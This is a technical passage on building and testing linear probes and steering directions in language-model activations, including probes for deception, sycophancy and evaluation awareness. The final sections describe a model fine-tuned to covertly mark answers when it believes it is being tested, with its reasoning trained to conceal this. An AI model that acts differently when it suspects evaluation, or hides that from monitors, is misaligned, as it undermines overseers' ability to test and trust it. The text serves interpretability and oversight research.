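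In Checkervarty's experiments, where a model wrote both classes and its style could largely cancel out, hundreds of synthetic texts usually did no harm, though there were exceptions. When the prompt gave only a definition and one example, going from 80 to 590 of Llama 3.3 70B's conversations lowered the AUROC for instruction following from 0.78 to 0.71. Even so, it seems worth having the same model write negatives to match the extra positives, though the spam experiments don't test this. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, and a model that can write varied spam may be much worse at writing varied examples of a subtle kind of misalignment.

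### Setting a data budget

Checkervarty proposes a way to estimate, before seeing any real traffic, how much data a new concept needs. The procedure below adds a stability check to that method.

1. **List the kinds of conversation in which the concept could occur.** For overclaiming, these might be coding agents reporting on their work, medical advice, summaries of research, sales copy, and a model describing its own abilities. That makes $K = 5$ kinds.

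2. **Generate a small set and tag every text with its kind.** Both classes should appear in every kind. The half-gain size within one kind was 7 to 17 texts for all three of Checkervarty's concepts, so 40 texts per kind is a reasonable start.

3. **Measure transfer.** Train a probe on each kind, score it on the others, and take the median AUROC, $T$.

4. **Decide how many texts to write.** Checkervarty estimates the ratio between the mixed and single-kind half-gain sizes as

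$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

The ratio is 1 when transfer is perfect and $K$ when it is at chance. If the half-gain size within one kind is 12, then at $T = 0.95$ the ratio is 1.4 and the half-gain size of the mixed set is about 17. At $T = 0.7$, the ratio is 3.4 and the half-gain size is about 41. Reaching 90 percent of the gain on a curve with $k = 1$ takes nine times the half-gain size, which is about 150 texts at $T = 0.95$ and 370 at $T = 0.7$.

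These estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured ratio on 12 of 14 test sets of real conversations, but on only 8 of 13 synthetic sets. For instruction following on synthetic texts, it gave a ratio of 3.0, while the measured median was 6.3. A researcher who has only synthetic texts should therefore plan for at least twice the estimate.

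5. **Check whether more texts still help.** Train on half of the set and then on all of it. If the AUROC rises by less than 0.01, which is the threshold Checkervarty uses, more texts of the same sort are unlikely to help. If it has levelled off too low, change the prompt or add a missing kind.

6. **Check the direction if it will be used for steering or compared with others.** Split the set in two, keeping matched texts together, and compute a direction from each half. If halves with 100 texts per side agree at 0.6, the noise formula gives $c \approx 67$. An agreement of 0.95 requires $N = 19c$, or about 1,270 texts per side.

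7. **Use real examples as soon as there are any.** Keep some for testing, because transfer between synthetic texts cannot reveal how far they all differ from real ones. The rest can go into training. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 real examples, half of them high-stakes, improved a probe trained on synthetic data. Even with 256 real examples, a probe that had also trained on the synthetic set did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

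## Recording activations and computing the direction

A 200-token story produces 6,400 activations in a 32-layer model, but the formulas for computing a direction take one activation per text. The researcher has to choose a place in the network, a layer and a set of tokens, and these choices can matter as much as the formula. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on new kinds of text. With the same formula, the AUROC was 0.571 using only the last token's activation and 0.722 using the average over the reply's tokens.

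### Residual stream or attention heads

Most studies record the residual stream, but some record the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Li and colleagues did this in 2023 to make models more truthful. Li and colleagues trained one probe per head, ranked the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation data, and changed the activations only at the highest-ranked heads.

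Probing individual attention heads can locate a concept more precisely, but it takes many more probes. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer needs 1,024 of them, and some will score well by chance. A concept that many heads contribute to may also be hard to detect in any single head. The residual stream is the better place to start unless the aim is to identify the heads involved.

### Choosing a layer without peeking

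The exact layer often matters less than we might expect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probes at ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The AUROC for telling true answers from false ones was 0.82 to 0.89 an eighth of the way through the model, 0.96 to 0.97 just before the middle, and 0.94 to 0.95 at seven eighths. From three eighths onwards, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any one model and concept. For their main experiments, they fixed the layer in advance at 44 percent of the depth, and its AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

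A common mistake is to try every layer on the test set and report the best score, which is partly luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) estimated the error by choosing the layer on separate data instead, and found that picking the best of twelve layers on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The error was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings. It averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191, and in 9 of 36 comparisons a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because it was chosen on the test set.

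The remedy is to split the texts three ways, into training, validation and test sets. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) gives a clear procedure:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each number in the activation on the training texts, and use them to rescale all three sets.
2. Train a probe at each layer with several penalty strengths.
3. Pick the penalty and the layer on the validation texts. If there is a tie, take the stronger penalty and the earlier layer.
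4. Score the chosen probe on the test texts.

Cross-validation can replace a separate validation set when there are too few texts for one. Bajwa and Poesio divided their training texts into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this for each part. They kept matched texts in the same part so that the probe was never trained on one text and scored on its near-copy. This procedure selected layer 12 of 32 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy. For deception, however, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, which gave little basis for choosing among those ten layers. Validating on a different genre would have been a harder test. Even cross-validation is unreliable with only a handful of positive examples, and Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their layers in advance.

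Another option is to use all the layers. Hazenoot and colleagues trained one probe per layer and then a second classifier that combined the probes' scores. They trained the second classifier only on scores for texts that were not in the probes' training data, because scores for the training texts would have overstated the probes' accuracy. This method suits detection, but it doesn't produce a single direction that a researcher can use for steering or compare with other directions.

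A probe may also be most accurate at a later layer than the one that computes the concept, because the residual stream carries information forward from earlier layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead picks the layer where the average score of the positive texts rises most steeply. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that the most accurate layer may be the one where the contrasting texts differ most in surface form, and picks the layer where the concept's direction stops changing much.

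Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to choose both the layer and the token. They ran a model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. In LLaMA-2-13B, the swaps that made the model more likely to answer "TRUE" included a group over the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark recorded from the latest layer in that group. Patching takes more work than a sweep of probes, but it bases the choice on how the activations affect the model's output.

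A layer that works well for detecting a concept may not work well for steering. For high-stakes situations and sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio found that steering had the most effect at layers 6 to 10, about ten layers earlier than the best layer for detection.

### Last token, average or learned weights

Activations should come from tokens where the concept can appear, but not from tokens that reveal the label. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception data from opposite instructions followed by the same text. Like Zou and colleagues, they recorded activations only from the reply (7 of 56 tokens), because the instruction reveals the label.

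There are several ways to turn the remaining tokens into one score. Most of them are weighted averages,

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, (w \cdot h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $w$ is the direction, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. Reading the last token puts all the weight on $t = T$. Mean pooling gives every token the weight $1/T$, and it makes no difference whether we average the activations or the scores. An attention probe learns the weights from a second vector $q$:

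$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{r} \exp(q \cdot h_r)}$$

Max pooling, in its usual form for scores, keeps only the highest value of $w \cdot h_t$.

The best choice of tokens depends on where the evidence is in the text. Any part of a conversation can make it high-stakes. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's probes that used every token reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for those that used only the last. Last-token probes did better on sycophancy, where the replies followed a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" and only the end showed whether the assistant had given in to the user. The best last-token probe reached 0.879 on a new subject, and the probes that averaged over the reply did worst. The attention probe stayed competitive, and in one example it put 38 percent of its weight on the answer token.

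Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern. Averaging over tokens instead of using the last one lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016 and raised it for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, though the gains for sentiment could be due to chance. Max pooling did worse in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. However, Sadeghi and Becker computed the direction from last tokens and applied it to every token, although activations at other tokens have a different mean and spread. Hazenoot and colleagues used max pooling both to train their probes and to apply them, and it was the best method for two of their three topics. Pooling the same way in training and in use is therefore safest.

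If activations are read at the last token, every text should end in the same token. Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the full stop because those at the last word sometimes differed mainly by which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### The chat template

Chat models receive conversations in a template that marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens. Although these tokens are the same in both groups of texts, their activations differ because attention brings in information from the rest of the conversation. In the emotion study, one of the most informative positions was the colon just before the assistant's reply.

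Template tokens can provide a fixed position for recording activations, but they can also dominate an average. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes training texts, they made up 53 percent of the tokens and diluted the signal, so the researchers kept the template in the model's input but left its tokens out of the average.

The wording around a text also affects probe accuracy. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven versions, from the bare sentence to a prompt that defines the concept, and the accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3 to 5 percentage points. The format should match that of the texts the probe will be used on. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, ran chat models on plain text without a template, so their results may not apply to a monitor used on real chats.

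### Centring and cleaning the activations

Centring subtracts the average activation of the training texts from every activation. It doesn't change the difference of means, because the average cancels out. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) point out in *Pretty Linear Liars* that centring does the same job in regression as the constant $b$. Centring does affect cosine similarities and principal components. Without it, cosine similarities partly measure what all the texts have in common, and principal components can point towards the overall average.

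Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset separately because activations for statements and for their negations have different averages. Centring makes it easier to see whether the same direction separates true from false in both datasets, but a monitor that scores one conversation at a time has no average to subtract for a new kind of text. They also found that many of their training sets gave a poor estimate of the probe's constant term, which sets the cut-off. A direction can therefore transfer to new texts when its cut-off does not, and AUROC won't show this because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

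Many researchers also divide each number in the activation by its standard deviation. A probe trained on the rescaled numbers has weights for those numbers, so to get a direction we can use on raw activations, we have to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its number.

To clean the vectors further, the emotion study removed the main directions of variation in neutral text from each one. This is safe only if the concept doesn't vary in that text. In LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark removed the top few principal components of sets of true and false statements, and probes could then detect almost no information about truth in what remained. If the "neutral" texts for a truth direction contained many factual errors, the same step could remove the truth direction itself.

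### Four ways to compute the direction

Let $\mu^+$ be the average activation of the texts with the concept, and $\mu^-$ the average of those without it. The difference of means is

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

With matched texts, the difference between the two averages, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, equals the average of the differences within pairs. This method has no settings to tune, but it ignores how much the texts vary within each group. Tyagi and Heimersheim use a similar method that scores a text by its cosine similarity to $\mu^+$ minus its cosine similarity to $\mu^-$. This amounts to rescaling both averages and every activation to length 1 before projecting onto the difference.

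Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference of means for that variation:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in an activation vary together among texts of the same group. Multiplying by its inverse divides each part of $d$ by the variance in that direction, so a gap between the groups counts for more where texts of the same group vary less. If both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

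For activations of 4,096 numbers, $\Sigma$ has almost 17 million entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more texts than dimensions. The usual fix adds a constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction:

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker correction, and a very large one gives back the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values on truthfulness and sentiment. Detection worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. That average variance was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so it makes no sense to copy a value of $\lambda$ from one model to another.

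These tests used new texts from the same datasets, which favours the correction. Other kinds of text may vary in different ways, which would make the correction fit them less well. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark used it only on test statements from the training dataset and used the plain difference elsewhere. On new datasets, the plain difference was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, but less accurate in the 7B version.

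Logistic regression learns the direction from the labels. It models the probability that text $i$ has the concept as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. Marks and Tegmark prove that for Gaussian groups with the same covariance and unlimited data, this gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis.

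The penalty $\lambda$ matters more when data is limited. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear boundary can perfectly separate almost any labelling of the texts, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the probe has found the concept. Without a penalty, the weights would then grow without limit, and their direction would approach the one that gives the widest margin. That direction depends only on the texts closest to the boundary, which may be few.

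The remaining method, which Zou and colleagues used, works on matched pairs. It takes the difference $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ within each pair and finds the first principal component of these differences, the direction $u$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\sum_i (u \cdot \delta_i)^2$$

Squaring makes this method more sensitive to badly matched pairs. If the text with the concept is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, length cancels out of the difference of means, but its squares add up, so length can dominate the principal component. Centring the differences first would make this worse, because it removes what they share. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so it has to be chosen using the labels. Hazenoot and colleagues, who use a related method, flip a vector whenever its scores on the training texts correlate negatively with the labels.

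### Ridge regression connects the formulas

Ridge regression predicts the label as an ordinary number and penalises large weights. Its solution shows how the difference of means relates to the discriminant direction. The derivation of the weight follows Emneby and colleagues.

Centre the activations and the labels, and describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions of the data. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so we can find the weight for each direction separately. Along one of them, let $z_j$ be the coordinate of text $j$ and $f_j$ its centred label. The best weight minimises

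$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w \left( \sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda \right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing by the number of texts $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, f)}{\text{var}(z) + \lambda / n}$$

For a two-class label, the covariance equals $\pi(1 - \pi)$ times the gap between the two groups' averages along that direction, where $\pi$ is the share of texts that have the concept. The numerators are therefore proportional to the coordinates of $d$, and the penalty affects only the denominators.

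When $\lambda$ is very large, the denominators are all close to $\lambda/n$. The weights are then proportional to the coordinates of $d$, and ridge regression gives the difference of means.

When $\lambda = 0$, each coordinate of $d$ is divided by the variance along its direction. This is the variance over all the texts, whereas linear discriminant analysis uses the variance within groups, but the resulting direction is the same. The covariance matrix of all the texts is $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\, d d^\top$, and multiplying it by the discriminant direction gives

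$$\big(\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\, d d^\top\big)\, \Sigma^{-1} d = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\, d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d\big)\, d$$

The right-hand side is a multiple of $d$, so applying the inverse of the full covariance matrix to $d$ gives a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1} d$. The same is true after adding $\lambda/n$ to every variance, so ridge regression gives the same range of directions as Sadeghi and Becker's formula, with $\lambda/n$ in place of their $\lambda$.

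The weight formula also explains why a probe needs some penalty. In 10,000 texts, half with the concept, a direction unrelated to the concept will typically have a chance covariance with the label of about $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$ times the direction's standard deviation. Without a penalty, its weight is about 0.005 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.01, so directions in which the activations barely vary can dominate the probe by chance. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the two weights are about 0.0045 and 0.0005. Emneby and colleagues also found that a moderate penalty brings the probe's direction closer to one the model uses.

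### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that each one is

$$h = a \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + b \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $a$ is the concept, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and $b$ is a nuisance variable, such as the formality of the text. $b$ is independent of $a$ and has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The true direction of the concept is (1, 0).

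The nuisance averages out in both groups, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points in the right direction. But it is a poor classifier because the projection of $h$ onto (1, 0) is $a + 0.6b$, and the nuisance adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.8. The sign of the projection is correct only about 71 percent of the time.

The best separator is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the nuisance direction. It gives 0.8 for every text with the concept and −0.8 for every text without it. With a little extra noise, as in real activations, it would still be nearly perfect, yet it lies 37 degrees from the true direction. The table shows how $w_\lambda$ moves from the true direction to this separator as the penalty shrinks.

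| Penalty $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from the true direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 71% |
| 45 | (1.00, −0.08) | 5° | 73% |
| 4.5 | (0.92, −0.39) | 23° | 90% |
| 0.45 | (0.82, −0.57) | 35° | over 99.9% |
| Close to 0 | (0.80, −0.60) | 37° | 100% |

The classifier has to cancel the nuisance variation as well as detect the concept, so it improves as its direction moves away from the concept's. Marks and Tegmark use a similar example to explain why logistic regression can miss the direction of truth even when no other feature in the data correlates with truth.

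We can also recover the concept's direction from a probe by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of all the activations. The result is the pattern of change in the activations that goes with a higher score. Here that pattern is (0.8, 0), which points in the true direction. Sadeghi and Becker show that for the discriminant direction, this multiplication always gives the difference of means.

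In this example, the first principal component of the pair differences lies 47 degrees from the concept direction and only 6 degrees from the nuisance direction if the texts in each pair have unrelated values of $b$. If they share the same $b$, every difference is (2, 0), and the component matches the concept direction exactly.

Now suppose the texts are confounded, so that $b$ averages $+1$ in texts with the concept and $-1$ in the others. The group averages become (1.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8), and the difference of means is (3.2, 1.6), which is 27 degrees away from the true direction. The difference of means classifies 75 percent of these texts correctly, a higher accuracy than the true direction had before. Its accuracy falls to 63 percent on new texts where the nuisance is unrelated to the concept.

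The separator (0.8, −0.6) would still classify perfectly, because the nuisance also varies within each group and the covariance matrix reveals its direction. But no formula can recover the concept's direction from these activations. To see why, write the nuisance as $b = a + e$, where $e$ is independent of the concept and averages 0. Then

$$h = a \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + e \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

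A model with a true concept direction of (1.6, 0.8) and an independent nuisance would produce exactly the same data. If the nuisance never varied within a group, every activation would be (1.6, 0.8) or (−1.6, −0.8), and all four methods, including the separator, would return the direction between those two points instead of the concept direction. The only remedy is to add texts in which the concept and the nuisance occur separately.

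### Which method to choose

Logistic regression or ridge regression, with the penalty chosen on validation data, is the natural choice for a monitor whose input will resemble the training texts. The monitor only has to score texts accurately, so its direction doesn't have to match the concept's.

The difference of means is also worth testing when the input will differ from the training texts. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on new kinds of text, logistic regression averaged over tokens did best for deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means at the last token did best for sycophancy.

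The difference of means is the better starting point for steering or for comparing the directions of several concepts, because it estimates how activations change with the concept. Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The difference of means is also the safer choice with only a few dozen texts, since it doesn't require estimating the covariance or tuning a penalty.

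We have little reason to prefer the first principal component of pair differences when we know which text in each pair has the concept. Looking at several components can still show whether the pairs differ along more than one direction.

Once the activations are on disk, computing both a probe and a difference of means takes very little compute. A low cosine similarity between them doesn't mean either is wrong, as the two-dimensional example shows. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations first makes the comparison fairer. If the similarity is still low, the probe may depend on a few unusual texts or on chance patterns in directions where the activations barely vary.

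## Testing whether the direction reads the concept or something that travels with it

Any of these formulas can return a direction that separates the two groups of texts by something that only correlates with the concept. The tests below start with the easiest, which reuse texts the researcher already has, and end with those that need new texts.

### Held-out texts

The researcher first scores held-out texts of the same kind, which were not used to compute the direction or choose the layer. An AUROC near 1 on the training texts but near 0.5 on the held-out texts indicates memorisation. As in cross-validation, texts that share a setup must be on the same side of the split.

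A pass shows only that the probe learned something the two sets have in common, which may be a confound.

### A word-count classifier

The next step is to train a classifier on word counts alone and score it on the same held-out texts. If it does about as well as the probe, you can't tell from these texts whether the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, a word-count classifier scored 0.914, compared with 0.942 for the difference of means.

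Noël ran this check on a test set that several studies of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rely on. The set has 400 prompts labeled "testing" or "deployment" (ordinary use). The counts of 725 words separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone and 0.515 after shuffling the labels. The testing prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests, so words like "choice" and "write" indicate the label. Word counts also gave an AUROC of 0.993 on a standard set of harmful and harmless requests.

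If the word-count score is high, the probe may be relying on words, but the score doesn't prove it. To check, the researcher needs other test texts in which both groups use the same vocabulary.

### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by recognising particular items and recalling their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, but gives every occurrence of a word the same random label. Here is a small example for parts of speech:

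| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| dog | noun | verb |
| cat | noun | determiner |
| runs | verb | verb |
| the | determiner | noun |

Since "dog" and "cat" now have different control labels, grammar doesn't help the probe, which can get these labels right only by recognising each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels. A probe that gets 95 percent of the real labels and 60 percent of the control labels right has a selectivity of 35 points. If it gets 90 percent of the control labels right instead, its selectivity is only 5 points, and recognising words could account for most of its success on the real labels.

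Hewitt and Liang tried this with 45 parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point gain in accuracy is not a reason to prefer it. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On the second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) but more selective (31.4).

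Concept probes usually have one label per text, and giving each text its own random label doesn't work as a control task. A held-out text's random label is unrelated to the training texts, so any probe will score about 0.5. The random labels have to be assigned according to something that recurs in both the training and held-out texts, such as the setup, the template or the token's position.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes detected more than position. The probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier positions work more often, so a probe could beat chance by recognising position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffled the real labels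 among activations at the same position, so that only position still predicted the label. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this shuffled control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure only the probe. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5 percent of the random part-of-speech labels right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The control task may be easy because the activations contain information about word identity. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe's score could come from recognising individual items, but doesn't prove that it does.

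### Random directions

A direction unrelated to the concept can score well if the researcher searches over enough layers. Suppose its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently at each of ten layers. About half the time, at least one layer will have an AUROC above 0.68 or below 0.32. A researcher who assumes that a low AUROC only means the direction has the wrong sign could mistake either result for a real finding.

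The control is to put random directions through the same search. They can be random vectors, but it's better to keep the texts and destroy only the labels. For matched pairs, this means flipping the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

$$d_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \, (h_i^+ - h_i^-), \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

The real direction fails if its score lies within the range of these random ones.

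Noël applied this control, with 200 random draws, to published evaluation-awareness directions for four Qwen2.5 models. The published score was the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer. The random directions averaged 70 to 116 percent of the published score, depending on the model and prompt format. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the random directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with the other.

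### Hard negatives

Researchers can test whether a probe has learned a correlate of the concept by running it on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but don't express it. A high false positive rate on these texts, at the threshold the researchers intend to use, is a sign that the probe has learned a correlate.

*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers study misalignment, tried this on deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The test texts contained falsehoods but no intent to deceive:

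- sarcasm, and games in which the user asks for wrong answers only
- characters who don't know better, such as a medieval peasant
- an actor reciting a deceptive line, or a translator translating one

The probes often had high false-alarm rates on these texts, partly because of what researchers train such probes on. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested eight earlier probes on characters who contradict the facts, observes that some probes described as deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies.

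Neighbouring concepts also make good hard negatives. Natarajan and colleagues used a language model to write a test set for each of their 16 types of deception, then scored every probe on every set. The probe for a given type beat the general baseline probe on that type in 12 of 16 cases. But it was among the three best probes for that type in only 8, so a probe's name doesn't reliably indicate what it detects best.

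### New formats, topics and languages

A direction can pass all these tests and still depend on the kind of text it came from, so the researcher should also leave one format, topic or language at a time out of the training texts and test the direction on it. Translated texts are easy to add for this. The worst result matters more than the average. For instance, probes for truth can work on plain statements but fail on negated ones.

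A probe can also do worse than chance on a new dataset. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained a probe on one deception dataset and tested it on another. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.298. Reversing the direction would raise this to 0.702 but make the probe fail on the data where it had worked. Training on more varied styles raised the AUROC on unseen styles by only about 0.06.

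### Natural text and unnamed cases

Synthetic texts leave out most of what people write, so the researcher should also use the direction to score a large collection of real text and read the passages with the highest scores. If the probe has failed, those passages will have something other than the concept in common. Hollowell found, for example, that many of the fear vectors responded to racing hearts.

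Reading only the highest-scoring passages can mislead. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that confirmation bias can lead people who train a probe for a concept to assume too readily that it found the concept. Whoever judges the passages should therefore not see the scores, and the sample should include passages with medium and low scores.

Testing for a rare concept also requires counting false alarms. Suppose the concept occurs in 100 of 100,000 conversations, and a cut-off catches 90 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The other 99,900 conversations produce 999 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of the flagged conversations contain the concept.

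The last test uses situations that imply the concept without naming it, like the painkiller doses in the emotion study. It identifies probes that respond only to explicit discussion of the concept. A fear probe with this flaw scores high on an essay about fear, but its score doesn't rise when a user describes taking a fatal dose.

### Evaluation awareness: context or format

This last test is especially important for evaluation awareness, because evaluators rarely tell a model that it is being evaluated. The model has to infer this from clues, which differ between evaluations.

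A common way to train a probe for evaluation awareness is to contrast benchmark questions with real chat requests, which differ in format as well as context. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context on Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions and by taking conversational test items from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often each probe classified the prompts as tests.

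| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected the format. Rewriting the chat requests in formal language without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the cause was the template rather than the tone.

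Training on all four kinds of prompt appears to fix the problem, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. The conversational items are the opening lines of ordinary dialogues, so it's unclear how the model could tell that they belong to a test. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

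A model may recognise tests by their format, so format isn't always just a confound. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. In models under 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90 percent of the reasons given. In models with close to 12 billion, the share fell to about 60 percent, and the models more often recalled known benchmarks or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the same probe could plausibly track test recognition in a small model and only format in a large one.

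### Sixteen prompt pairs on six models

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained on pairs of short prompts instead of benchmarks. They took 16 pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They computed the difference of means at the last token in each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

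They then checked whether the direction could separate real conversations from three benchmarks. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MASK (prompts that pressure the model to lie). They used GSM8K, TruthfulQA and part of WildChat to set a cut-off, and measured AUROC on 100 MASK prompts and 100 other WildChat prompts, repeating this with ten samples.

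The direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. However, the results for random directions were reported layer by layer. A fairer comparison would also use the best layer for each random direction, and doing so gave AUROCs of up to 0.72 on Noël's models and test set.

In one model, Nemotron 49B, the direction also reversed on MASK when Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens. The middle layers had an AUROC of about 0.3, and the cut-off set on the other two benchmarks put "test" on the wrong side. The direction thus separated benchmarks from chats, but benchmarks didn't always fall on the same side, which is hard to explain if the direction simply represents being tested.

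Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences because the prompts in each pair differ only in the key words. However, matching the prompts can't prevent directions from overlapping inside the model, so the probe may respond to exam style even though no pair contains exam-style text.

They also compared the probe with what the models wrote. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to MASK prompts. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models random directions did at least as well. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

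The choice of prompt pair can reverse a conclusion. Noël combined test announcements with ordinary-use prompts to make 36 pairs. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between a direction's score and the model's size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. For one test announcement, changing only the ordinary-use prompt moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies disagree on whether the scores rise or fall with model size, and both results lie within this range. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. These estimates are rough because there were only four models, but Noël calculates that ranking models reliably takes about nine prompt pairs, even under generous assumptions.

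### Ten probes on a model with known awareness

None of these studies could check whether the model had recognised a particular prompt as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to signal when it had. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the sign from the model's reasoning.

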